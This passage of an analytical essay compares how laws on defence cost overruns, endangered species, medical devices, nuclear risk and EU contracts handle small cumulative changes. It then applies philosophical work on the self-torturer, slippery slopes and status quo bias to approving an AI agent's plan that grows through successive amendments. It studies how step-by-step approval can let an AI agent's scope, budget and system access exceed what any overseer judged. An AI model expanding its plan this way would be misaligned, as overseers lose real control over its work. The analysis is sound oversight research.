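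Congress required every later report on such a programme to show the first estimate, the 2006 substitute and any later revision, according to the text of the provision in PolicyRisk's *Baseline Description*, an online copy of the statute. The reset therefore spared these programmes a formal breach over past growth but kept that growth visible. An organisation that adopts a baseline rule when many of its projects are already far over their first budgets could do the same.

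For other programmes, officials may replace the original baseline only after a critical breach. They must notify the congressional defence committees in the next regular report and give their reasons. The rule does not require prompt notice. GAO had found in 2005 that waiting for the next regular report meant Congress learned of new baselines an average of six months late, and in some cases a year.

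The department has more freedom to revise the current baseline. Its policy allows revisions at major reviews, after a fully funded restructuring, after a breach, or when the programme has changed so much that the old goals are impractical. It forbids revisions made to avoid a breach, but enforcing this rule, unlike applying the 30% and 50% tests, requires judging why someone wants the revision.

The original baseline is still not permanent. If officials replaced it after the fourth round in the fighter example, the new original baseline would be $168.9 million, and four more rounds of 14% would take the unit cost to $285 million before the next critical breach. Officials can also gain the right to replace it much sooner, because a 25% rise over the current baseline counts as critical even if the total rise since the start is only 25%. The law limits cost growth between thorough reviews but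 not over a programme's whole life.

### What a breach leads to

A significant breach requires a report and nothing more. After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must find the root cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme, of finishing a reduced version, and of reasonable alternatives. Since 2009 the Secretary must then terminate the programme unless he or she certifies five things to Congress. The current list, in PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, is that:

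1. The programme is essential to national security.
2. No cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability.
3. The department's independent cost office considers the new estimate reasonable.
4. The programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it.
5. Its management can control the cost.

A certified programme normally loses its most recent approval to proceed, and managers must restructure it to address the cause of the cost growth. The U.S. Code's *Critical cost growth in major defense acquisition programs*, an earlier printing of these rules, barred most new contracts until the programme was approved again. The baseline comparison determines when this review happens, but reviewers then judge whether the programme is worth continuing at its new price.

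The department rarely cancels a programme after a critical breach. By 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had terminated two under the 2009 rule, although it recorded 20 critical breaches from 2009 to 2015. The warning can also come late. More than half of the breaches from 2007 to 2015 happened after production had begun, and up to 285 days could pass between a manager first believing that a critical breach had occurred and the Secretary's certification.

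Breaches have become less common. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of 2.4 a year over ten years beginning in 2012, compared with about 5.7 a year from 1997 to 2009. The second test may have encouraged more honest first estimates, as Congress hoped, but budgets were also tight, and the department started fewer programmes and cancelled some troubled ones. Few analysts credit the act itself with the decline. The amendment clearly improved detection, but it is unknown whether it reduced cost growth.

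### When the measure moves instead of the baseline

Even when the baseline is fixed, people can disagree over what to count. The planned cost of the Comanche helicopter programme fell from $37.9 billion to $32.9 billion, but the number of helicopters fell from 1,213 to 650, so the unit cost rose by 62%. The Department of Defense excluded the effect of the smaller order and reported a rise of 18%, which kept the programme below the 25% threshold for a critical breach. GAO calculated that without such adjustments, 19 programmes would have needed certification between 2001 and 2003, instead of 10.

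The department's concern was reasonable because a smaller order spreads development costs over fewer items, which raises the unit cost even when managers have done nothing wrong. In one case, the department cut an order for small bombs from 24,000 to 12,600. The price of making each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the official unit cost rose by 17%. Congress later allowed a programme to keep its approval after a critical breach if a change in quantity was the main cause. To qualify, the programme's cost without that change must be no more than 5% above its current baseline and 10% above its original one, and the smaller order must not be a response to rising costs.

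Managers can also change a programme to get a better result on the measure. The Congressional Research Service cites a news report that the Marine Corps cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and that the programme manager said the cut was meant to avoid a critical breach. If only cost were compared with the baseline, this would have counted as a success. Comparing the quantity with the original plan as well would have shown that the Marines were getting 47 fewer helicopters.

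### The law in 2026

The four percentages are still in force. Counsel Stack's copy of *Cost growth definitions*, saved in May 2026, lists no amendment to that section since 2021. A December 2024 law ordered the department to also report cost growth at the same thresholds for its most secret programmes, which the act had left out.

A law of December 2025, by contrast, raised the cost levels at which a programme counts as a major defense acquisition programme. PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* gives the new levels as $1 billion for research and development or $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. The old levels were about $525 million and $3.1 billion in 2020 dollars. Programmes that use the rapid prototyping and rapid fielding routes are also exempt, as are certain software programmes. The act requires neither comparison for programmes that are exempt or below the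 new levels.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has asked for a rule requiring Congress to reauthorise a programme after its second critical breach. In the fighter example, the department could replace the original baseline after the fourth round, but the programme would need a vote in Congress to continue beyond the eighth.

### Protected species and the "slow slide into oblivion"

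Under the US Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must ensure that nothing it carries out, funds or permits is likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. The agency consults one of two wildlife agencies, which writes an opinion on the project. If the wildlife agency considered only the harm each project would add, it could approve a series of small losses that together threaten the species. Suppose a bird has 1,000 breeding pairs and needs 500 to survive, and each new project destroys 3% of the remaining pairs. After 23 projects, fewer than 500 pairs would be left.

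In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), a US appeals court rejected how the fisheries service had assessed the operation of federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers, where several kinds of salmon and steelhead trout were at risk. The service had treated the dams, and the operations it believed the government had no power to change, as part of the existing background. It then compared the proposed operations with a hypothetical way of running the same dams and asked whether the difference would be appreciable.

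The court objected that this method would allow a species to be destroyed gradually, as long as each step was modest enough. It called this "slow slide into oblivion" one of the ills the act was meant to prevent. The service had to add the effects of the proposed operations to the existing harm and ask whether the fish could survive and recover under the combined conditions.

The court accepted that an agency jeopardises a species only if its action makes the species' situation worse than before, so the ruling did not make the original state of the river the standard. A dam operator doesn't have to undo a century of damage, but it can't use that damage to make further harm look small.

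The regulatory definition of "environmental baseline," which the wildlife agencies adopted in 2019 and reworded in 2024, follows the same approach. The baseline is the condition of the species in the affected area without the consequences of the proposed action. It includes past and present harm from all human activity and the expected effects of federal projects that have already completed formal consultation. It is therefore close to a counterfactual baseline, and it worsens as agencies approve more projects.

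Because this baseline moves, it can't protect the species alone. Protection depends on the next step, when officials add the project's effects to the baseline and judge how the total would affect the species' prospects of survival and recovery. The 20th project affecting the bird would face a harder review than the first, because far fewer pairs would be left. But the regulations define jeopardy as an appreciable reduction in those prospects, so an official could still dismiss a small enough loss. The court's aggregate test makes that mistake less likely but still possible.

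If the wildlife agency finds jeopardy, it must suggest an acceptable alternative if there is one. If there is none, the project generally cannot go ahead unless a committee of senior officials grants an exemption, which is rare. If someone later changes an approved project in a way that causes effects not considered in the agency's opinion, the agencies must reopen the consultation. They therefore compare the changed project with the version that officials reviewed, regardless of how many small changes were made in between.

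### Medical devices that resemble earlier devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

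Once the FDA has cleared a device, another maker can use it as the predicate for a new one, so a chain can form, as in trials that compare each new drug with the last. But the device maker has more choice over the comparison. It may choose an old or mediocre predicate instead of the best available one, or even a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily stopped selling, because the law excludes only those that the FDA or a court has removed.

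The best-known chain of predicates led to the ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Surgeons had abandoned some of those devices because they failed too often. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, when registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

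Limiting the size of each step would not have fixed the weakness in how the hip was cleared. Each part of the design resembled something already on sale, because different predicates supported different parts, but nobody had tested how the complete implant performed in patients. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the whole clearance process, because similarity to an earlier device does not establish that either device is safe. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full approval, with evidence of safety and effectiveness, for this kind of hip.

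The FDA uses a stricter comparison when a company modifies its own device. The company needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if the change is a major one to its intended use. Under 2017 guidance, the company must compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version, not the version currently on sale. If a company has already made five software changes that were each too small to need clearance, it has to consider the combined effect of all six when it plans a sixth.

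This prevents unreviewed changes from adding up without limit, but each new clearance moves the reference forward. Because a company may use its own previous device as the predicate in each submission, a series of cleared versions could still drift away from the first. The FDA examines every step, but nothing in the process requires a comparison with the first version.

Devices that use AI have an additional route, which developed from the FDA's 2019 proposal for updating machine-learning software. Since 2022 the law has let a company submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future modifications and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. FDA guidance recommends comparing the device after each modification with the unmodified version and assessing the combined effect of all the modifications.

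Congress added a rule that only the version the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes made under the plan, can serve as a predicate. If an AI program for reading scans went through ten planned updates, a competitor would have to show equivalence to the version the FDA examined, not to the tenth update.

### Nuclear plants: the increase and the total

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses two numbers when the owner of a nuclear plant wants to change the terms of its licence. One is how much the change would add to the plant's risk, and the other is the plant's total risk. Its *Regulatory Guide 1.174*, last substantially revised in 2018, applies both to the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core:

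| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Treatment |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider the change |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it if the total can reasonably be shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The NRC considers it even without a calculation of the total |

Parallel limits, ten times stricter, apply to large early releases of radioactive material. The numbers are guidelines, and the owner must also preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

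Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 40 in a million per year, and its owner proposes a series of changes that each add 5 in a million. Each change falls in the middle band. After about a dozen changes, the total would reach 100 in a million, and the NRC would no longer accept increases of that size. A limit only on the size of each increase would not have stopped the series.

Very small changes are harder to stop. If each added 0.9 in a million, the same plant would need 67 of them to pass 1 in 10,000, and the guide does not require the owner to calculate the total risk for any of them. The NRC reduces this problem in two ways. Under the guide, if there are signs that the total may be considerably above 1 in 10,000, the focus should be on lowering the risk rather than adding to it. For changes in the middle band, reviewers also consider the cumulative effect of earlier changes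 and whether the plant's risk has been rising.

The limit on total risk is an absolute standard, not an original baseline. If a plant's risk began at 1 in 100,000, it could rise almost tenfold before reaching the limit, while a plant that began at 9 in 100,000 has little room for an increase. Comparing each plant with its own starting point would show how much the first plant's risk had risen, but it would also treat the second plant's high initial risk as acceptable because the plant started with it.

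### Public contracts in the European Union

In EU procurement, contract changes raise concerns about fairness to other bidders as well as cost. If a city awards a €10 million contract and then expands it to €20 million, companies that lost or never entered the competition might have offered better terms for the larger job. Article 72 of the EU's 2014 public procurement directive sets out when an authority may change a contract without a new competition.

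The combined net value of successive small changes must stay below 10% of the initial contract value for goods and services, or 15% for construction, and also below the value at which EU procurement rules apply. Cuts therefore offset increases. On a €10 million construction contract, two additions of €600,000 would be allowed, but a third would bring the total to €1.8 million, above the €1.5 million limit. If the authority had also removed €500,000 of work, the third would be allowed, because the net increase would be €1.3 million.

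The limit applies to each change separately when the change is necessary extra work that only the original contractor can practicably do, or when a careful authority could not have foreseen it. Each such change may raise the price by up to 50% of the original contract value. Three additions of €4 million to the same €10 million contract would each be within the limit, although together they would bring its price to €22 million. Because the percentage always refers to the original value, permitted increases do not compound, but the directive sets no numerical ceiling on their sum.

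Article 72 controls these larger changes through other conditions. The authority must show that each change meets the legal grounds, publish a notice of it, and not use successive changes to avoid the procurement rules. A change made because of unforeseen events must also not alter the contract's overall nature. These conditions make it harder to invent reasons for expansion, but a project with several genuinely unforeseen events could still grow far beyond what the bidders competed for.

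Under the directive, if a contract has an indexation clause, which adjusts the price for inflation, the authority uses the updated price as the reference value. This rule and the Nunn-McCurdy Act's use of constant dollars both separate the growth of a project from a general rise in prices, but neither removes the effect of a price that rises faster than inflation.

### How the legal tests differ

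| Rule | What officials compare with | How the reference can move | What happens when a limit is crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-McCurdy, current baseline | The latest approved baseline | Defence officials approve a new one | Report to Congress; for a critical breach, termination unless certified |
| Nunn-McCurdy, original baseline | The baseline from before development | Officials may replace it only after a critical breach | The same |
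| Endangered Species Act | The species' condition without the project, then its chances of survival and recovery | The condition changes as harm builds up; the survival standard stays | The project must change or stop, unless exempted |
| Clearance of a new device | A predicate chosen by the maker | Each FDA clearance adds a possible predicate | The maker must seek another route to approval |
| Changes to a cleared device | The maker's most recently cleared version | The FDA clears a new version | The maker must seek a new clearance |
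| *Regulatory Guide 1.174* | The plant's present risk, and a fixed limit on the total | Present risk changes with the plant; only the NRC can change the limit | The NRC normally refuses, or reviews more closely |
| Article 72, small changes | The initial contract value, for all changes together | Only through an indexation clause | New competition, unless another ground applies |
| Article 72, extra or unforeseen work | The original contract value, for each change separately | Only through an indexation clause | New competition, unless another ground applies |

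Who sets the baseline matters as much as the percentage limit. Before 2006, the Defense Department could approve new baselines for the programs whose costs Congress was monitoring, so even a 5% limit would have been easy to meet. A medical device maker can't reset the baseline for its own changes, because only an FDA clearance does that. Google's framework for AI models similarly compares a model with the last version that received a full assessment, but Google both proposes the changes and carries out the assessment.

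The rules for wildlife and nuclear plants let the baseline change with present conditions, but they also rely on a second standard that does not change with it. Device clearance has no such standard, because a new device can pass by being as good as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. The hip implant could therefore be lawfully cleared through a long line of predicates without good evidence that it worked.

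A limit can reasonably be stricter when the consequence of crossing it is mild. A 15% rise in a weapon's unit cost leads only to a report, so Congress can tolerate some false alarms. An EU authority that exceeds a limit may have to stop work and hold a new competition, which could cost more than the disputed change. That gives the authority a strong reason to classify the change as unforeseen.

Changes that cancel out do not count toward any of these limits. By counting 14 rebaselinings for one fighter, GAO showed how often officials had changed their minds about what the programme should cost, which no percentage could show.

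## The argument for comparing with the original plan, and the objections

Several of these laws make officials look at the total change as well as the latest one. The case for doing so depends on what an approval covers. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When an approver accepts a plan, the approval covers that plan and any departures the approver would have thought minor.
2. Departures that are each minor compared with the version before can add up to a major one.
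3. Someone who judges only the separate departures has not judged the total.
4. A process that requires only step comparisons can therefore carry out a plan that nobody has judged.

The second premise follows from adding up the increases. The third is a point of logic, because a manager can think $10,900 reasonable compared with $10,000, and $11,881 reasonable compared with $10,900, without having any opinion on $11,881 compared with $10,000. By the eighth request in the database example, nobody has compared $19,900 with the original $10,000.

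The first premise needs the most care, because the argument applies only when the approver accepted a particular plan or set limits on it. A manager who approves a database move doesn't expect every detail to stay fixed, so swapping one backup tool for another needs no new decision. If the manager said "move it, whatever it costs", they approved the $19,900 version from the start and have no reason to complain under this argument.

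The conclusion is only that an unjudged plan can go ahead. An approver might add up the changes without being asked, and a plan that no one judged might still be a good one.

### "Only the future matters"

Economists advise people to ignore sunk costs, which they have already paid and cannot recover. If that is right, the approver should ask only whether the next step is worth taking, and the original plan is irrelevant.

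Suppose the finished move is worth $15,000 to the company and a half-finished one is worth nothing. When the eighth request arrives, the company has spent $14,000 and needs another $5,900 to finish. It should pay, because it will get something worth $15,000 for $5,900. The project will cost $4,900 more than it is worth, but stopping would lose $14,000.

An approver who counted every cost and benefit this way at each request could choose well without the original plan. The record would still be useful evidence, because seven earlier rises suggest that another may follow the last $5,900.

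The reasoning fails if the approver ignores small drawbacks. Suppose each of 200 amendments saves $50 and adds two minutes of database downtime, which the approver rounds to zero. Each amendment looks like a clear gain, but together they add more than six hours of downtime.

It can also fail when harm accelerates. If one hour offline costs the company $100, nine hours $8,100 and ten hours $10,000, the tenth hour adds $1,900 of harm and the first only $100. An approver can work this out from the total downtime, but not from a form that lists only "one additional hour". Showing the current total would solve this problem as well as a comparison with the original would.

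Calculating future costs and benefits can show which option is best, but it doesn't determine who has the authority to choose it. If the board allowed the manager to spend $13,000, the fourth request needs the board's consent even if its benefits far exceed its cost.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, gives an everyday example of a past choice that limits what someone may do now. Someone promises to buy milk on the way home. If the nearest shop closes early, the inconvenience of walking to the late-night shop is a good excuse for arriving without any. If they missed closing time because they went for a beer, they should make the walk, even though it is just as inconvenient. Similarly, an agent that chose an expensive host in its second amendment can't use the cost of switching back to excuse exceeding the budget in its sixth.

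White generalises this into the Hypothetical-Plan Rule. It applies when you once knew enough to plan for your present situation and nothing relevant has since changed in a way you couldn't have foreseen. Under the rule, you should not do something now if it would have been unreasonable to plan on doing it then and a reasonable alternative is still open. White thinks the rule seldom conflicts with the advice about sunk costs, because few people would plan to put more money into a failed venture, and ventures usually fail for reasons the investor did not expect.

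### "Each amendment renewed the approval"

The company might answer that someone with authority signed all eight amendments, and that each signature accepted the whole plan as it then stood.

This is sometimes true. If the manager reads the entire plan at the fifth request, sees that it now costs $15,386 and accepts it, they have judged a new plan. The original then loses most of its authority, as it does after a formal rebaselining, which some laws allow only under certain conditions. But if the form mentions only a 9% rise, the manager's signature shows only that they accepted that rise.

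White's view of responsibility supports half of the company's answer. In the milk example, you have to defend both going to the pub and then going home without milk, taken together, because you could have foreseen the outcome. A manager who signs the eighth amendment with the other seven on file likewise has to answer for a $19,900 project. But people are often responsible for things they never considered. The manager's responsibility for the total is a reason to examine it before signing, which a step comparison doesn't require.

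Earlier approvals may discourage later approvers from examining the reasons for a change. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes a similar effect in legislation in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy. People may assume that the reasons for an existing law are probably sound, and so accept further proposals that rest on the same reasons. Similarly, an approver who sees that colleagues have accepted "we need more capacity" four times may take it as a good reason the fifth time, though if those colleagues reasoned the same way, only the first of them examined it.

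### "We knew least at the start"

The original plan was partly guesswork, and the agent learns about the database by working on it. It may seem odd to give the plan any weight once the agent has better information.

An approver can compare an amended plan with the original and still approve the amendment, for example after seeing the extra $9,900 and learning that the company had twice as many records as anyone thought. White's rule also allows for this, since it doesn't apply when circumstances have changed in ways nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

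The rule also depends on how detailed a plan someone could have made. White says he could not have decided a week ahead how much time to spend on email today. Likewise, the company could not have known which backup tool would work best, but it could have decided that the agent must not delete customer records, or that the move was not worth more than $15,000. What the company didn't know early on is therefore a better reason to relax the details of a plan than to relax limits like these.

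The current plan also contains less knowledge than the objection implies. It is the result of eight decisions, each about one change and based on what people knew that week. What they learned at the sixth request may show that approving the second was a mistake, but a step comparison at the seventh will not reopen that decision. New knowledge is a reason to review the whole plan, including the amendments already in it.

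Finally, although the company knew least at the start, it also had the most options, including hiring someone else or staying with the old host. By the eighth request those options may be gone, and the next increase looks acceptable partly because refusing it has become so expensive.

### "No single step goes too far"

This objection is a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. Similarly, if none of the eight amendments turned an acceptable plan into an unacceptable one, the approver apparently had no grounds for refusing any of them.

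In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn posed a version of the problem in which the choices matter. A person agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through the body. According to the essay's 1994 reprint, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that the wearer can't feel the difference. Once a week he may either leave the dial where it is or advance it by one setting and receive $10,000. He may never turn it back.

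Every week he has the same clear reason to advance, because he will feel no different and be $10,000 richer. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million. But he can easily feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and the highest are so painful that he would give up all his money to return to 0. His preferences are therefore circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers 0 to 1,000.

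At the start of each week he may try any settings before the dial returns to its place, so he can find out in the first week what 1,000 feels like and doesn't get there through ignorance. Philosophers broadly agree that he should take some of the money and stop before the pain is too bad, but they disagree about why, and about whether he must choose a stopping point in advance.

#### Counting the small harms

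Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning contains a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, explain the mistake. Suppose the wearer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. Since his descriptions of the lowest and highest settings differ greatly, his descriptions of some neighbouring settings must differ a little. He should treat that difference as evidence of slightly more pain, and at some point the extra pain will not be worth $10,000.

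If this is right, the wearer could in principle use the trial data to estimate the best stopping point in advance. He would need no special resolve to stop there, because the next step would not be worth taking, even considered on its own.

One argument for this view is that if harms and benefits can be added up, a thousand steps that each do more good than harm can't do more harm than good in total. So if the total is bad, at least one step was bad, even if nobody noticed which.

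Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the view gives the wrong answer when someone faces only one choice. They imagine Barry, who has mild back pain and is offered $100,000 to take a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for him to accept, even if his pain already matches a setting at which the self-torturer ought to have stopped. If we must judge each choice on its own, the two cases should have the same answer.

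Tenenbaum and Raffman also consider a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of cancer. The choice is identical every time, so under the standard theory of rational choice, a smoker with stable preferences should smoke either every cigarette or none. They think it is plainly rational to smoke a few and quit. An agent's permissions can work the same way. If each permission carries an independent 1% chance of a data breach, 70 of them together carry about a 50% chance, even though the seventieth is no riskier than the first.

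Arntzenius and McCarthy's argument is strongest where harm is easy to measure, as in the database move. An approver can count every dollar and minute without rounding small amounts to zero. It is harder to measure each small loss in how well staff understand a system.

#### Stopping somewhere acceptable

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer has a "vague project": to live a life relatively free of pain. Writing a book is another vague project. No particular hour of writing is essential, and reading one more newspaper article will not stop the author from finishing, but an author who always reads one more article will never finish. A series of choices can therefore be irrational even though no single choice in it is irrational.

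On this account, the wearer must stop somewhere acceptable but doesn't have to decide where in advance. If he plans to stop at 25, changes his mind and stops at 26, he has more money and feels no worse, so Tenenbaum and Raffman don't consider the change irrational. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that someone who abandons the planned stopping point should expect to keep going to the end. They answer that people often stop in time without such a plan, as when someone stops browsing the web with enough time left to finish a memo.

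Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their account can't justify changing the theory of rational choice if vague projects are merely instances of the sorites paradox. White objects that the account doesn't specify when a vague project entitles someone to turn down a better immediate option. For example, an author should leave the office if a nearby power plant is leaking radiation, even though staying to write would contribute to the book.

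Another of Tenenbaum and Raffman's examples, the amnesiac self-torturer, illustrates the main difficulty for organisations. He forgets each earlier step and has no reason to expect another, so he seems rational every time he accepts the money, even though he ends up in agony. An approver who sees only the latest request is in much the same position. Someone who remembers the whole series may be able to stop without a rule, but eight approvers who each see one request can't rely on memory in this way.

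#### Choosing the stopping point first

Quinn's solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keep to it. White counts Bratman and the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou among those who favour such plans. The exact point may be almost arbitrary, as long as it falls within an acceptable range. It is hard to explain why the wearer should stop there, because he still prefers one more step and can still take it.

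Andreou has also suggested that some of these paradoxes might be resolved because the same action fits several descriptions. Turning the dial from 399 to 400 is trivial, but it also completes the turn from 0 to 400, which may be terrible. Her work extends the puzzle to the environment, and she and others have seen similarities between pollution and self-torture, according to a research blog from the University of Reading. She argues that a single person or a united group can do serious damage this way, without any conflict of interest between people. The same could therefore happen in an organisation where one conscientious person approves every change.

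White thinks a plan made in advance is useful but can't fully explain the wearer's mistake, because a wearer who drifted up to setting 1,000 without ever making a plan has also gone wrong. White argues that this wearer should choose as if he had adopted a reasonable plan at the start, and that it is a mistake to judge each setting only against "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor".

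White borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson for finding a reasonable stopping point. When neighbouring settings are too close to compare, the wearer compares settings at wide intervals, such as 0, 50, 100 and 150, and stops at the highest one that he prefers to all the earlier ones. If 300 is better than all the earlier settings but 350 is worse than some earlier setting, he stops at 300.

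An approver can use the same method. The manager may not be able to say whether a plan costing $16,771 is clearly worse value than one costing $15,386, but may easily compare $19,900 with $10,000. The objection is right that there may be no identifiable step at which the plan became unacceptable, but that doesn't mean every step should be approved. Any exact limit will be somewhat arbitrary, since there is no good reason to allow a 30% rise but forbid a 31% one. Several limits might work equally well, and any of them gives successive approvers the same place to stop.

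### Volokh on why people let small changes pass

The self-torturer chooses alone, and his steps are too small to feel. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, studied groups, in which people may notice a small change and still not oppose it. He calls this small change tolerance. It is one of many mechanisms he identifies for slippery slopes, in which one decision makes a later one more likely.

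*Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, illustrates the slippery slope with a parable that libertarians tell about a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in water that warms slowly. The parable suggests that people react to the loss of their rights in the same way. The post presents the frog story as unchecked.

He also gives a social reason for such tolerance, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*. Suppose your neighbour chooses candidates by their views on banning .50-calibre rifles. If you don't expect that ban to lead to broader laws, you may think the neighbour a bit extreme. People who don't want to seem extreme or petty therefore have a reason to let small changes pass. A manager who contests a $900 rise in front of colleagues runs the same risk. This explanation applies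 even when people notice the change, so it doesn't depend on the discredited experiment with jars of pennies. But he supports it with plausible motives and examples, which don't show how often the effect occurs.

Legal rules are often unavoidably vague at the margins, Volokh writes in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* (The Volokh Conspiracy), so courts can extend a precedent in small steps. A judge can include a case just outside the old boundary, and the next judge starts from the new boundary.

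One of his examples shows how hard it is to prove that a slope exists. In 1993, a vice chairwoman of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that there was a "slippery slope" towards banning smoking in public places, and said the concern was children's access to cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments*. This sequence fits a slippery slope, but the commission might have banned it anyway without the earlier measure.

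Volokh's account also suggests when small changes should not lead to large ones. A clear boundary makes it harder to extend a rule slightly. If people already expect a series of changes, someone who objects to the first is less likely to look extreme. People's attitudes also depend on the reasons they think lie behind a decision, so a narrow reason gives little support to the next proposal. If the agent gets access to a third system because the old host's logs are stored there, that reason doesn't support access to a fourth, whereas "more access makes the work faster" would support access to any number of systems.

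An approver who fears a slippery slope may refuse a useful first amendment because of the others that could follow. A limit on the total change from the original plan reduces this problem, because the approver can accept the first amendment on its merits, knowing that the limit will stop the series later.

### "Preferring the original is status quo bias"

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It cites a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% preferred their own service and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8%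 preferred the more reliable one. Someone who favours a $10,000 plan because it came first may be making the same mistake.

But by the eighth request, the status quo is more plausibly the $18,280 plan that everyone has been working with. Bostrom and Ord distinguish two senses of "status quo": the current value of something, and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The original baseline may not fit either sense. Status quo bias could just as easily lead people to keep the seven amendments already in the plan when someone wants to undo them.

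Their Reversal Test is still useful for checking particular terms of the original plan. Someone who thinks raising a quantity would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be bad too. If they think it would, they should explain why the present value is better than those on either side, since few values are likely to be. If they can't, they have reason to suspect bias.

Suppose the approver doesn't want the agent to use more than two systems. Two is the right number because the agent has to copy data from the old host to the new one, so using only one would also be bad. The limit of one hour offline may be harder to defend. If the approver thinks 50 minutes and 70 minutes would both be worse, only because an hour is the figure in the plan, the preference looks like bias.

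Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of changing and the risk of a bad outcome can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Once a plan has been amended, these reasons often favour keeping the current version, since going back to the original also has costs and risks.

Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the Double Reversal Test, to take such reasons into account. In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and a safe, permanent treatment restores it. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become more intelligent than they were at first. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this, so they conclude that the treatment would probably have been good even without the poison.

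In the database example, suppose a fault slows the old host, and the company gives the agent access to a third system to keep the move on schedule. If the company sees no reason to withdraw that access once the fault clears, the third system probably belonged in the plan from the beginning. If it would withdraw the access because the system holds payroll data, it had a reason beyond habit to prefer two systems.

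In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord extend the example to a series of poisonings and treatments that leaves people far more intelligent than today, and ask whether someone should have prevented a rise at any point. This reasoning is sound if every step is a real improvement. But if each step only seems no worse than the last, the same reasoning would lead the self-torturer to setting 1,000, so a critic's failure to name the bad step doesn't show that the total change is good.

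According to another footnote, the Reversal Test tends to give a less definite result for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. The test is therefore weakest when a plan has moved furthest from its baseline.

The charge of bias would be more serious if the argument claimed that original plans are better. But its premises are about what the approver has authorised and judged, and someone with no preference for the original could accept all of them. Bostrom and Ord test whether a change has good consequences, and they leave open that other moral constraints may apply.

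### What survives

Despite the objections, someone with the authority to do so must still judge a plan as a whole after it has changed a lot, though the plan need not keep to the original. The approver could judge it without referring to the original, by treating the amended plan as a new proposal and counting all its costs. Doing so for every amendment would be slow, and comparing each amended plan with the original is a quick way to tell when a full review is due.

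If the total rise were limited to 30%, the database agent's fourth request would trigger a review. The manager might then approve the $14,116 plan and make it the new baseline. That would be consistent with the argument, because the manager would have judged the plan that the agent carries out.

The original plan is binding in its own right mainly where the approver set a limit for a reason that still holds, such as a ban on deleting customer records. Its other terms are a fixed point for measuring change, and the approver can alter them freely after looking at the total change.

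The first premise causes the most trouble because nobody can reliably reconstruct which changes an approver would have considered minor. An approver who wants to avoid that dispute has to state the permitted departures in the first approval, before there are any amendments to defend. Even then, the argument requires only that someone judge the total, so a manager who glances at $19,900 and signs has met the requirement, even if the decision is poor.

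## Staged execution by AI agents: what the approver sees and what each rule would catch

Someone who gives an AI agent a long task today can usually read the whole plan before work begins. After that, they see individual actions or file diffs, or nothing if another AI model approves the actions.

### How current agents ask for approval

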